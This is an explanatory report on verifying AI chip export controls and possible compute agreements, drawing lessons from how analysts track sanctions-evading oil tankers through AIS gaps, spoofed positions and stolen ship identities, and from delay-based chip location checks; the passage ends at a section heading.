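# Verifying international compute controls: lessons from tracking sanctions-evading oil tankers

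## How the oil price cap and AI chip controls work, and how goods escape them

When a government restricts what firms may sell, to whom and on what terms, the evidence of whether they complied is usually in foreign ports, warehouses and company registers, where the government has no inspectors. Under the oil price cap, in force since December 2022, a coalition of Western governments lets its firms help ship Russian oil only when the oil sells at or below a set price. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Both rules have been evaded on a large scale.

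Analysts have tracked sanctions-evading oil tankers for four years. Chip tracking is newer, and it would have to work much better than it does now to verify the further limits on AI computing that some researchers want governments to agree on. How much of the tanker experience applies to chips depends a good deal on the details of the two sets of rules.

### The price cap

The oil price cap binds firms in the coalition countries (the G7, the EU and Australia), not Russia or the refineries that buy its oil. The coalition countries agreed to stop importing Russian oil themselves, so the cap concerns cargoes going to other buyers, chiefly in India, China and Turkey. Under guidance from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2023), American firms may provide trading and brokering, finance, shipping, insurance, flag registration and customs brokering for such a cargo only if the buyer paid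 no more than the cap. The guidance does not restrict ship inspection, refuelling or pilotage. An Indian refiner can pay any price as long as it does not use coalition firms for the restricted services.

The coalition applied the cap through shipping services because Western firms dominated them. Russia had the oil and could find buyers, but each cargo of crude also needed a tanker, financing and insurance against spills. Liboreiro, in *Why the EU wants to end the price cap on Russian oil*, describes the cap as a compromise between Europe, which wanted to cripple Russia's oil income, and Washington, which worried about an unstable market. The cap therefore leaves the oil flowing and tries to take away part of the profit. This makes it hard to police, because a tanker full of Russian crude with a Greek owner and a London insurer may be lawful, depending on the contract price, which satellites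 can't photograph.

The cap applies from the sale that sends the oil to sea until its first sale on land after clearing customs outside Russia. Under the American rules, Russian crude no longer counts as Russian once it has been refined in another country, for example into diesel in India, but blending it with other crude does not have that effect. The EU has since gone further. *Recent EU and UK sanctions imposed against Russia* (Paulson 2025), written for a ship insurer's members, reports that from 21 January 2026 the EU bans imports of fuel that refineries in other countries make from Russian crude, with exemptions for five countries.

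Insurers and shipowners do not normally see what a buyer paid for the cargo, so the coalition uses price-cap attestations, which are signed statements that the buyer paid no more than the cap. OFAC groups firms by their access to price information. Traders and commodity brokers know the price and keep the invoices and contracts. Banks and ship's agents ask for those papers where practicable and otherwise accept a signed statement from their customer. Insurers, shipowners and flag registries rely mainly on signed statements. Firms must keep their records for five years. In exchange, they get what OFAC calls a safe harbor, which protects them from penalties if they relied in good faith on a statement that turns out to be false.

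OFAC tightened this in December 2023. Shipowners now need a statement before each loading, and most insurers and registries need one within 30 days of loading. They must also be able to demand an itemised bill for freight and insurance. The cap excludes those costs, so a seller could invoice the oil at the legal price and recover the difference through an inflated freight charge. A customer's refusal to provide these documents counts as a warning sign, and a firm that wants to keep its protection must report the refusal to OFAC and stop dealing with that customer.

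There is still a financial incentive to sign a false price statement. A mid-sized crude tanker carries roughly 700,000 barrels, so every ten dollars a barrel above the cap earns the seller an extra seven million dollars, and the statement costs nothing to produce. By early 2026 Sweden and Finland were citing the spread of falsified documents as a reason to replace the cap with a full ban on services.

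### The level of the cap

The coalition capped crude at 60 dollars a barrel in December 2022. Caps on refined products followed in February 2023, at 100 dollars for more expensive products and 45 for cheaper ones. The price of Urals, Russia's main export blend, began climbing past 60 dollars in mid-2023, but the crude cap stayed at that level for another two years. In July 2025 the EU replaced the fixed level with a formula, which Paulson describes. It sets the cap 15% below the average Urals price of the previous six months. The Commission recalculates the cap twice a year and leaves it unchanged if the new figure is within 5% of the old one. The EU's cap fell to 47.60 dollars on 3 September 2025 and to 44.10 on 1 February 2026, and the UK adopted the same figures. A cap of 44.10 implies an average Urals price of about 52 dollars.

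War with Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices jumped, so the formula was set to raise the cap just as Russia's income was rising. In July 2026 the EU paused the adjustment until 15 July 2027, with an interim review before then, according to EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service. The EU also has a legal basis for banning maritime services for Russian oil altogether, which would make the cap redundant. UK P&I Club's *EU Sanctions* (2026), a ship insurer's circular, reports that the EU had not decided to activate the ban by late July.

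The United States kept the original 60-dollar cap and in June was still the only G7 member outside the moving cap, according to Payne's *EU may keep Russian oil price cap unchanged* (2026). American policy on Russian oil has also wavered. A temporary waiver for seaborne crude lapsed on 17 June, according to The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026). By October the Treasury had licensed imports of Russian diesel until April 2027, according to webindia123's *US Treasurys OFAC issues licence permitting Russian-origin diesel fuel imports* (2026).

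The European cap seems likely to stay at its current level for now. On 23 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a further package that would list more than 70 additional vessels and block every tanker with Russian insurance. *Єврокомісія представила 22-й пакет санкцій проти Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from h.ua, mentions no new cap level in its summary of the package. Every member state must consent before the package can take effect.

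### Why Russia could build its own fleet

Every service that the coalition withheld had a substitute. Old tankers can be bought freely, Russian insurers can cover them, and some flag registries do little vetting. Once a ship's owner, insurer, financier and flag are all outside the coalition, nobody needs a price-cap attestation and the cap no longer applies to the cargo. Liboreiro describes Russia buying dilapidated ships for this purpose. The result is the shadow fleet, tankers that carry sanctioned oil outside mainstream Western ownership, insurance and oversight.

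Governments responded by sanctioning the ships one by one. A listing by the EU shuts a vessel out of EU ports and bars EU firms from serving it, and the list passed 670 vessels in July 2026. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, found that sanctioned shadow tankers still carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026, while tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried 37%. More of the shadow fleet now sails openly under the Russian flag. Russian-flagged tankers delivered 47% of the fleet's Russian oil that month, up from 6% a year earlier, and their number rose from 20 to 62.

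A Russian decree forbids oil sales under any contract that applies the cap, directly or indirectly. S&P Global's *Putin extends Russian oil ban tied to G7, EU price cap* (2026) reported that the decree had been extended to the end of 2027. On a plain reading, a cargo that complies with the cap has to leave Russia under a contract that doesn't mention it, and someone further down the chain then attests to the price.

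### The chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls goods, whereas the price cap controls services. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an early 2026 guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporting an item, reexporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a country may require a licence, depending on the item, destination, user and use. The licensing rules therefore continue to apply each time a chip is resold, but the price cap stops applying to a barrel once it is first sold on land.

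BIS controls AI chips by performance. Chips above its thresholds fall under control number 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. BIS introduced the rules in October 2022 and revised them a year later. Applications to sell to China long faced a presumption of denial, but on 13 January 2026 BIS moved some earlier-generation chips to case-by-case review. The conditions include independent testing in the United States, checks on the customer, and limits on renting the hardware remotely to users from China, Russia and several other countries. Some of the trade is therefore legal, as with Russian oil, so anyone who found an advanced American chip in a Shanghai datacenter would have to check whether it was licensed before concluding that the export was illegal.

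An AI chip passes through several companies before it is used. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip and pays a contract manufacturer, usually in Taiwan, to make it. A server builder mounts it in a machine, often with seven others. Distributors buy the machines in bulk and sell them to resellers, who sell them to datacenter operators, with freight forwarders and warehouses in between. (The largest customers skip most of these steps and deal directly with the designer or server builder.) The operator may use the machines itself or rent them by the hour to customers it never meets. The designer knows its distributors well and their customers less well. After a second resale, it may know little more about the buyer than the name on an end-use statement, the buyer's declaration of who will use the goods and for what.

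Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that the export rules forbid. It can happen at any handover after the servers leave the builder, and the three prosecutions that Morrison Foerster summarises all centre on the resale stage. In the case that prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper, a network allegedly sent or tried to send at least 160 million dollars' worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, using stand-in buyers and warehouses inside the United States. In another, a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry, placed the orders, and its papers named users in Malaysia and Thailand. The third concerns ALX Solutions, a Californian firm founded 20 days after the licence requirement began, which allegedly routed chips through forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. All three schemes ran through companies in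 the United States, where American prosecutors have the easiest access, so they are a poor guide to diversion that starts with a distributor abroad.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical mechanisms for controlling AI hardware, the export controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip after the sale, notice diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

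Russia responded to the price cap by replacing the services used to export oil it already had. Buyers cut off from advanced chips have a harder task because they must replace the chips themselves, which few firms in the world can make. Ansari expects chipmaking to become less concentrated, so he treats the time for building controls into hardware as limited. Smuggling and remote rental probably help restricted buyers get around chip controls in some of the ways the shadow fleet helps Russia get around the cap, but this is an inference from the two sets of rules, and nobody has measured it.

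### Compute agreements

One government imposes chip controls, and the countries they target never accepted them. In a compute agreement, states would instead agree to limit large AI training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, or to declare their chips and datacenters to one another. No such agreement is in force, and in April 2026 Ansari placed the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

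The closest existing requirements are domestic. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training above a threshold, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari found that both of these approaches and the UK's voluntary scheme relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

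An international agreement on compute would add a new offence, the undeclared datacenter, which is a computing site that a party was required to report but did not. States that sign could also consent to visits and measurements by inspectors. Russia has consented to neither for its tanker fleet, so outside analysts have had to study the fleet without its help.

### Setting tankers beside chips

Work on compute governance, including Ansari's, takes its precedents mostly from nuclear inspection. The pairs below are inferred from how the oil and chip trades operate.

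| Oil trade | Computing | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Chip | A crude tanker is some 250 metres long and keeps one identification number for life. A chip fits in a hand, and a large training run needs many thousands. |
| Port | Datacenter | A tanker leaves port within days. Chips stay in a datacenter for years, and people abroad can use them there. |
| AIS message | Location signal | Ships broadcast to anyone with a receiver. A chip would answer only a party that asks. |
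| Price-cap attestation | End-use statement | A price-cap attestation concerns what somebody paid. An end-use statement is a promise about later conduct. |

Datacenters are easier to track than oil tankers because they don't move, but the chips themselves are harder to track. A smuggler can move servers by ordinary air freight, where satellites can't pick them out.

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The signal comes from the ship's own equipment, so a crew can switch it off or broadcast a false position.

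Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites can detect ships and buildings at night and through cloud. A SAR image shows a ship's length and its location at a given time, but not its name, so analysts look for an AIS message that matches.

In cryptographic attestation, a chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. This doesn't show where the chip is, so checking its location also requires something like a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place that times how long the chip takes to reply. The US Chip Security Act concerns location checks.

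Each kind of evidence can be judged by who produces it, how hard it is to fake, and what it misses. A price-cap attestation comes from a party to the sale, who can fake it by signing a false statement and accepting some legal risk, and it misses every cargo that travels without coalition services. An AIS message comes from the ship under suspicion. A radar image comes from a satellite operator, which makes it an independent check, meaning evidence that the inspected party neither produces nor controls. Faking one would take a decoy the size of a tanker, but the image doesn't show the oil's price or owner. Cryptographic attestation is harder to classify because the chip sits in the inspected party's building while the key inside it comes from the manufacturer. To fake an attestation, a cheat would have to extract the key from the silicon or tamper with the hardware around it. Attestation also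 misses any chip whose holder prevents it from responding.

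## What ships' own position signals show

Most of what outsiders know about a tanker's movements starts with the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was designed to prevent collisions. A transceiver on board gets the ship's position from a satellite-navigation receiver and broadcasts it by radio every few seconds while the ship is under way, so that nearby crews can locate the ship in fog or darkness. International rules require AIS on ships above 300 gross tons that make international voyages.

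The transceiver sends two main kinds of message. Position reports give the ship's coordinates, speed, course, heading and MMSI (Maritime Mobile Service Identity), a nine-digit radio number that the flag state assigns and whose first digits indicate the country. A longer message, sent every few minutes, adds the ship's name, type, dimensions, destination, draught (how deep the hull sits in the water) and IMO number. The IMO number is tied to the hull. S&P Global issues it on behalf of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, and it is not reused after the ship is scrapped.

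Other ships and coastal stations pick up these broadcasts at short range, and satellites pick them up from orbit. Data companies collect and sell both streams, and public websites show a portion for free. None of these receivers can authenticate AIS messages, which carry no signature or secret key. People on board can change the MMSI by hand, according to Lloyd's List's *From zombie tankers to fake IMO numbers*, and the crew also types in the draught and destination. Woon and Ong, in *CIL Guide to Tracking Ships in the Dark Fleet*, a handbook for coastal authorities, found that the free websites generally pass on raw data without marking manipulated signals. Analysts have to infer manipulation from the track.

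### AIS gaps

A crew can hide a port call by switching off the ship's AIS transceiver, but analysts still know where and when the signal stopped and resumed, so they can work out whether the ship had time to visit a particular port. For example, a tanker might disappear 200 kilometres from Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and reappear at the same spot. If the gap lasted 40 hours, the round trip would need an average speed of between five and six knots (nautical miles per hour), which any tanker can manage. If it lasted ten hours, the trip would need almost 22 knots, and crude tankers don't go that fast, loaded or empty.

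A tanker's reported draught, the depth of its hull below the waterline, is a second clue. If the draught is greater after a gap in the signal than before it, the tanker has probably taken on cargo. An unchanged draught is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a crew hiding a loading can leave the old figure in place.

When a tanker stops broadcasting its position for good, analysts have no later position to measure from. Woon and Ong tested a leading commercial platform that had no satellite images and concluded that it could not locate such ships, which they describe as common in some regions.

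### Position falsification

Other crews leave the transceiver on and broadcast a false position. The tanker Skipper did so at least twice in 2025, according to *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) by SkyTruth, an American nonprofit that works with satellite data. From 5 to 9 July the ship's reported track ran towards Iraqi waters in a pattern that no real ship would follow. A radar satellite detected no ship at the reported position on 6 July, and the tracking firm TankerTrackers.com placed the Skipper at Kharg Island two days later. From 27 October to 8 December the ship broadcast a position off Guyana, but a photograph from 18 November shows it at a Venezuelan oil terminal. The US Coast Guard boarded it on 10 December.

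Crudely faked position signals are easy to spot. *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026), by the shipping-data company Lloyd's List Intelligence, shows three examples off Malaysia. In one track the ship never moves, in another it sails in a perfect circle, and in the third it runs back and forth along a straight line. A ship adrift or at anchor swings with wind and current, so its track is never that tidy. Elsewhere, a falsified track jumps between two positions too far apart for any tanker to have covered the distance in the time.

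A satellite picks up signals only from ships within its line of sight, so if a satellite over the South Atlantic receives a message that gives a position in the Persian Gulf, the position is false. This test works only when the false position is far from the real one. It couldn't distinguish a ship at Kharg Island from one in the waters off Iraq, a few hundred kilometres away.

Better fake tracks copy an ordinary voyage, including the approach to the berth and the departure. Lloyd's List Intelligence found at least 14 tankers that had simulated calls at the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair in the first half of 2025, and judged that nearly half of all voyages to the port in AIS data for that period were probably invented. Because these tracks have no odd shape to detect, analysts have to compare them with evidence from outside AIS, such as the port's records or a satellite image.

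### Use of another ship's identity

A ship can broadcast its true position under a false identity. Lloyd's List tracked the supertanker Macho Queen, which the US Treasury sanctioned on 21 August 2025 and which last broadcast its own IMO number the next day. On 26 September it reappeared as the Lavin, with the IMO number of a tanker scrapped in 2018 and an MMSI from landlocked Mali. It then switched to a Comoros MMSI that another tanker had begun using two days earlier. The cargo-tracking firm Vortexa concluded that the ship unloaded its Iranian crude in China on 21 October, still under the name Lavin.

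Each step left a contradiction that a patient analyst could find in public records. The same investigation found a large crude tanker broadcasting the IMO number of a Chinese tug, and another, originally named the Tia, broadcasting a number that appears in no register. The last digit of an IMO number is a check digit calculated from the other digits. The Tia's invented number passes this check, so a screening program that tests only the format would accept it.

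Such programs mostly compare a ship's number with a sanctions list. The National (2026) reported on a ship that passed through the Strait of Hormuz using the identity of a scrapped gas carrier, and quoted an analyst who expected the number to get past most automated screens because it was not on any list. Fleets also combine methods. C4ADS (2025), a Washington research group, describes a network of at least 25 tankers that used AIS gaps, false positions and swapped identities, first for countries such as Venezuela and then for Russia.

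### Sorting the whole fleet with AIS alone

Case-by-case work is slow, and more than 2,000 crude tankers are in service. In *Charting the Uncharted*, Fernández-Villaverde, Li and two other economists (2025) tried to classify all of them with a program. They started from about 330 million satellite AIS records for 2017 to 2023, covering around 2,160 crude tankers a year. They deleted impossible entries, such as speeds above 20 knots, and split each ship's record into port-to-port trips.

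The program then scores each trip for suspicion. A trip that starts or ends at a port in Iran, Syria, North Korea, Venezuela or Russia scores 1 if Western sanctions on that country's oil were already in force. For the remaining trips, the program checks for long AIS gaps. A gap counts as long if it exceeds 99% of the intervals between that ship's signals, so there is no fixed cut-off in hours. The study uses a ten-hour mark only to display gaps on maps and to separate short gaps from medium ones.

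For each long gap, the program calculates the average speed the ship would have needed to reach the nearest port in a sanctioned country and return, as in the Kharg Island example. It compares this speed with the recorded speeds of all tankers that year. If only a tenth of those speeds were as low, the gap scores 0.9. A second score covers ship-to-ship transfers. When two tankers have overlapping gaps, the program extends each ship's last heading in a straight line, checks whether the lines cross, and estimates how easily both ships could have met there.

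The program also checks how the ship moved, using the trip's average speed, how much the speed varied, and the distance sailed divided by the direct distance. Slow, erratic and roundabout trips look suspicious. A trip scores 1 if it has both a suspicious gap and suspicious movement, 0.5 if it has only one, and 0 if it has neither.

Finally, the program classifies each ship for each year using five figures: its average trip score, the share of trips on which it sat idle for two weeks, its age, the size of its operator's fleet, and its flag's record in port inspections. A standard method called k-means clustering treats each ship as a point in a space with these five dimensions. It picks two centres, assigns each ship to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The more suspicious group is labelled "dark" and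 the other "white". The dark group averaged 555 tankers a year, about a quarter of the fleet.

The k-means step always splits the fleet into two groups, whether or not the fleet divides that way, so the size of the dark group depends partly on the method. Every trip from a Russian port after the 2022 sanctions also scores 1, even if the ship broadcast its position the whole way and its cargo was sold legally under the oil price cap. The authors say that their several layers keep lawful ships out of the dark group, but for those trips only the ship's age, operator, flag and idle time can do so.

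The validation test covered 25 tankers, or 42 ship-years, that trade publications and investigators had already linked to evasion. The program agreed with those sources in 35 of the 42 ship-years (83%). A simpler version that used only age, operator and flag agreed in 23, so the AIS data added a good deal. One of the 25 ships was the Skipper, which the program classed as dark for 2022, three years before the boarding. *Financial Innovation* (Fernández-Villaverde 2026), a set of lecture slides by the lead author, adds a test on newer data, in which the program had flagged 12 of 14 tankers that the US sanctioned in July 2025.

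These scores are well above chance, since random guessing would have matched about a quarter of the ship-years. They don't give a false-alarm rate, because every ship in the test was already under suspicion. A program that called all tankers dark would have scored 100%. Some individual results were also checked against satellite images, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that images cost more than 3,000 dollars per trip, which is too expensive for checking the whole fleet.

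The program can't classify the roughly 700 crude tankers a year that broadcast nothing, some of which are laid up or out of service and some of which are probably evading. Two of its seven misses in the validation were years in which the ship had no AIS data. It also leaves out tankers that carry refined products. A ship that convincingly faked a voyage to Iraq would probably appear to be on an ordinary trip, and a ship using a scrapped tanker's number would enter the data as a different ship. The last two points are inferences from the program's design, which is meant mainly to find ships that go silent.

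### False alarms

Honest ships have AIS gaps as well, because satellites pass over any one spot only intermittently and messages in crowded waters overlap and interfere with each other. The clustering study allows for this by measuring each ship against its own habits. But this rule classes one in a hundred of every ship's intervals as "long", even if the ship is honest, and a ship that routinely goes silent raises its own threshold. The study found that in some years the two groups had similar shares of trips with long gaps. Most of the information is in where a gap occurs, so the program checks which port was within reach.

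Interference with satellite navigation can make a ship report false positions without the crew's involvement. On the afternoon of 5 July 2025, outside interference made the Skipper appear to circle an Iranian oil terminal for 33 minutes, a few hours before its operators began to falsify its track. SkyTruth distinguished this episode from the deliberate one that followed. Lloyd's List Intelligence uses circling as one of the patterns that identify faked tracks off Malaysia, so the shape of a track isn't enough to tell interference from deliberate falsification. The duration of the false track helps, as do the positions of nearby ships, because interference disturbs every receiver in the area at once, while deliberate falsification usually affects a single ship.

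Comparing a ship's signals with those of its neighbours helps less in a war zone. HFW's *Going dark*, a July 2026 briefing by a shipping law firm, reports that jamming and false signals have affected many ships around the Strait of Hormuz since fighting between the United States and Iran began in late February. Many innocent ships also switched off their transceivers for safety. HFW calls the resulting records "indistinguishable from deliberate sanctions evasion". A gap in a ship's signals near Kharg Island was strong evidence of evasion in 2025 but much weaker evidence by the spring of 2026. Russia's Baltic trade may be similarly hard to track, since Lloyd's List Intelligence also lists the Gulf of Finland as a hotspot for false positions.

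Position signals can implicate the wrong ship when another ship broadcasts its identity. In November 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Altomare, a Greek shipping company, and its supertanker Kallista, saying the ship had carried nearly four million barrels of Iranian oil early that year. Lloyd's List's *Greek owner Altomare was target of Iranian hackers, tanker identity theft* traced the cargoes to another tanker, the Limas, which was already under US sanctions. From December 2024 to February 2025 two ships hundreds of miles apart broadcast the Kallista's identification numbers (IMO and MMSI) at the same time. On 18 December one of them reported a position off Oman while the other sailed towards the Indian port of Paradip. Satellite images showed the Limas at Iran's Kharg Island that day and the real Kallista at Paradip the next.

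The Treasury removed the company and the ship from its list on 21 January 2026, two months after adding them. *Altomare SA and Kallista Removed from OFAC's SDN List* (Iloulian, 2026) points out that the Treasury gave no reason, so the identity theft remains the owner's explanation and the journalists' finding. A former official told Lloyd's List that the reversal was unusually quick. The Kallista may not be the only case. HFW refers to more than one US listing of an uninvolved vessel, and Wikiran, an Iranian dissident site that published the leaked shipping papers, reports that the Limas used yet another tanker's name in October 2024.

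Whatever evidence the Treasury relied on, AIS data showed the contradiction nine months before the listing. Anyone who searched for the Kallista's number would have found it in two places and had reason to stop and check. AIS is better at exposing an inconsistency than at proving that a particular ship did something.

### The Bella 1

In December 2025, American forces tried to stop the Bella 1, a sanctioned supertanker, in the Caribbean. The crew fled across the Atlantic, and US forces boarded the ship on 7 January 2026. *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs the ship's last year from its AIS position signals alone.

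The ship left Iranian waters by early February 2025 and spent about a month in and around the Strait of Malacca, where its signal cut out several times near Malaysian and Singaporean ports. It stopped transmitting off Sri Lanka on 24 March and reappeared off Iran on 1 July. Between then and mid-November, CSIS counted 17 signal shutdowns and 379 records of meetings with other ships. The tanker then passed through the Suez Canal and headed west. After the pursuit began, it stopped transmitting again. On 30 December it reappeared near the Azores as the Marinera, with a new MMSI and a Russian flag.

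Although the crew controlled the radio, its signals show the ship's route, where it deliberately or accidentally went silent, and when its identity changed. The identity change is the firmest of these findings, because bad reception can't explain a new name, MMSI and flag in mid-ocean.

The rest of the evidence is ambiguous. If the 379 meetings in four and a half months were separate events, the ship would have averaged nearly three a day, far more than a ship that holds about two million barrels could need for moving oil. CSIS calls them "pings", so the figure presumably counts repeated signals from ships that stayed close together. Two of the Atlantic gaps lasted six and seven hours, which would count as short in the clustering study. The ship moved one nautical mile during the second gap, which would fit either an oil transfer or an engine stoppage.

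CSIS concludes that the pattern makes a "compelling circumstantial case" for transfers of Iranian oil and that only satellite images could confirm it. The American warrant was for carrying sanctioned oil from Iran and Venezuela, but AIS has no field for what is in a ship's tanks. *Sanctions, Seizures and the Limits of Maritime Visibility*, a trade-press article in gCaptain, says that governments need evidence well beyond an AIS alert to board and seize a ship.

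### When penalties depend on the signal

Economists have long argued that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded or penalized for what it shows, which is known as Goodhart's law. AIS is a fair test of this because ships broadcast their positions for years before anyone sanctioned them based on AIS data. Each of the five tankers in the Lloyd's List investigation was sanctioned on a known date.

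| Tanker | US sanctions | Own IMO number last seen | Number it used afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tia | August 2024 | October 2024 | One that no register contains |
| Izumo | October 2024 | February 2025 | A Chinese tug's |
| Panda | January 2025 | By April 2025 | Two scrapped tankers' |
| Koen | January 2025 | July 2025 | A scrapped tanker's |
| Macho Queen | August 2025 | August 2025 | A scrapped tanker's |

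All five ships kept their own number until the US listed them, then gave it up within about six months. This fits the general argument well, but reporters chose these ships because they had committed fraud, so the table can't show how many sanctioned tankers kept broadcasting their own numbers. Other reporting by Lloyd's List links the growing use of scrapped ships' identities to increasing US pressure.

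The Skipper's record suggests that false signals corrupt only part of the AIS data. Between its two falsified episodes, the ship sailed from the Persian Gulf to China and back and then around South Africa, and SkyTruth found its reported positions accurate for that period. The operators falsified its position when accurate signals would have exposed a loading and otherwise left the system alone. In the clustering study, two thirds of tankers never fell into the dark group. AIS still works for most of the fleet, and analysts can spot the exceptions partly because they know what normal traffic looks like.

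Fernández-Villaverde takes a different view of how evaders behave, writing in his 2026 slides that they "leave the transparent system rather than lie inside it". That describes the gaps in his data, which stop in 2023, but it poorly describes the simulated port calls and borrowed identities of 2025. His method would have had trouble detecting those even if they had been common earlier. The share of tankers it classed as dark fell from 29.7% in 2017 to 23.7% in 2023, while sanctions multiplied. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors attribute the fall largely to new ships joining the legitimate fleet, though better lying by evaders would also lower the share.

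A location signal for AI chips would probably start in a worse position than AIS, although this is an inference and nobody has run such a system at scale. Crews benefit from keeping AIS on because it helps them avoid collisions, so most signals are honest and false tracks stand out. Chip owners get no similar benefit from reporting a chip's location. If export licences depended on these reports from the first day, there would be no earlier period of honest signals to compare them with.

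## Locating chips by how fast they answer

AIS relies on the position a ship reports. The leading proposal for AI chips, delay-based location verification, instead measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must have come from nearby.

Satellite navigation would work badly for locating chips. Its signals often can't get through datacenter walls, and attackers can imitate them, according to the guest commentary *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

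### From a time to a distance

A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called the challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number by using its secret key to compute a short code that nobody without the key could produce, then sends the code back. The landmark stops the clock and confirms that the code is genuine.

The challenge has to be random, because otherwise the chip could sign it early and the timing would mean nothing. The signature shows that the answer came from that particular chip and not from some other computer closer to the landmark. The time on the clock then sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

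maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The response time is halved because the signal has to travel out and back. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, so a chip that answers in 5 milliseconds is within about 500 km if the signal went through fibre, and within 750 km however it travelled. The larger figure is safer against a determined cheat, because radio links carry signals faster than fibre does. Routers and the chip itself also use up part of the 5 milliseconds, so the real distance is normally a good deal shorter.

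Suppose a chip is licensed for Malaysia and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. The table gives straight-line distances and the shortest physically possible reply times.

| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Quickest reply at the speed of light | Quickest reply over fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 10 ms | 14 ms |
| Southern tip of Hainan | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
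| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |

Hainan is the closest part of China to Singapore, apart from small islands in the South China Sea, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds can't be in China. A chip in Kuala Lumpur should easily answer that fast. A chip in Shenzhen can't answer in under about 17 milliseconds, whatever its owner does to the software.

Bangkok is harder because a chip there needs at least 14 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server over fibre. Light could travel from Singapore to Hainan and back in less time, so the server can't rule out that the chip is in China, and Thailand needs its own landmark. Hanoi is harder still because the Chinese border is less than 200 km away, a difference of about 2 milliseconds over fibre, so even a landmark in the city would need very steady timing.

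With several landmarks, an investigator can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. This gives a rough area, usually small enough to tell one country from another. According to AI Frontiers, earlier research suggested that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check reveals nothing about the customer's data or work, or the chip's exact position.

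### What a slow answer means

A fast answer proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may mean that the chip is far away, the network is busy, or somebody delayed the reply on purpose.

Cheating is still much harder than with AIS. The Skipper's operators could falsify its position because it was just a number in a message. A chip's owner can delay a genuine reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so tampering with its speed mostly makes the chip look further from every landmark. According to AI Frontiers, such tampering would probably produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which would be a reason to investigate.

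Investigators would also have a steadier baseline than they have for ships. A datacenter doesn't move, so the delay between one of its chips and a given landmark should stay about the same from month to month, and a lasting change would stand out. This is an inference from how networks behave, and it applies only to chips that were in the right place when the checks began.

### Where the method can fail

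A chip at its declared location doesn't always answer at the same speed, because replies queue behind other traffic and the internet may send them by a different route from one hour to the next. Whoever runs the landmark has to set a time limit that allows for these delays, so a more distant chip whose reply isn't delayed could also meet it. Each millisecond between the limit and the fastest reply from the declared location allows for about 100 km more fibre. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) list checks that the US government could introduce within about a year, and warn that fast private lines can make a chip appear closer than it is. They propose dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely.

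The method also assumes that the key never leaves the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer as that chip from anywhere. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents show the key is on the chip, where it is tiny and hard to remove. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, a motivated attacker with highly specialised tools might still try. Anyone can copy a ship's IMO number because it is public, but a smuggler with thousands of chips would have to steal thousands of keys, assuming each chip has its own.

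Landmark servers are a more efficient target, because whoever controls one can falsify the timing for every chip it checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers set up the landmarks. This is practical because the manufacturers already write the chips' software, but it means that companies that profit from the sales would also control the measurements. An independent check would need a regulator, or another party with no stake in the trade, to run or audit the servers.

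The largest gap is probably in transit, because a chip can answer only once it is installed, powered and connected to a network. Erich Grunewald told Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them to China. This kind of diversion happens while the chips are unable to answer.

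The method would catch such a chip because it never started answering from Malaysia when it should have. This requires a list of which chips should answer, from where and by what date, and Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry for this. Even with a registry, a chip waiting in a warehouse for a power connection looks the same as a broken chip or one running in Shenzhen with its link to the landmark blocked. When a tanker stops transmitting AIS, analysts at least know where and when the gap began, but they have no such starting point for a chip that has never answered.

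A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A chip that answers promptly from Kuala Lumpur may be working for a customer in Shanghai, and some American chips may now lawfully be in China. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but treat it as a first line of detection, followed by video checks or visits when a reply looks wrong.

### The tests so far

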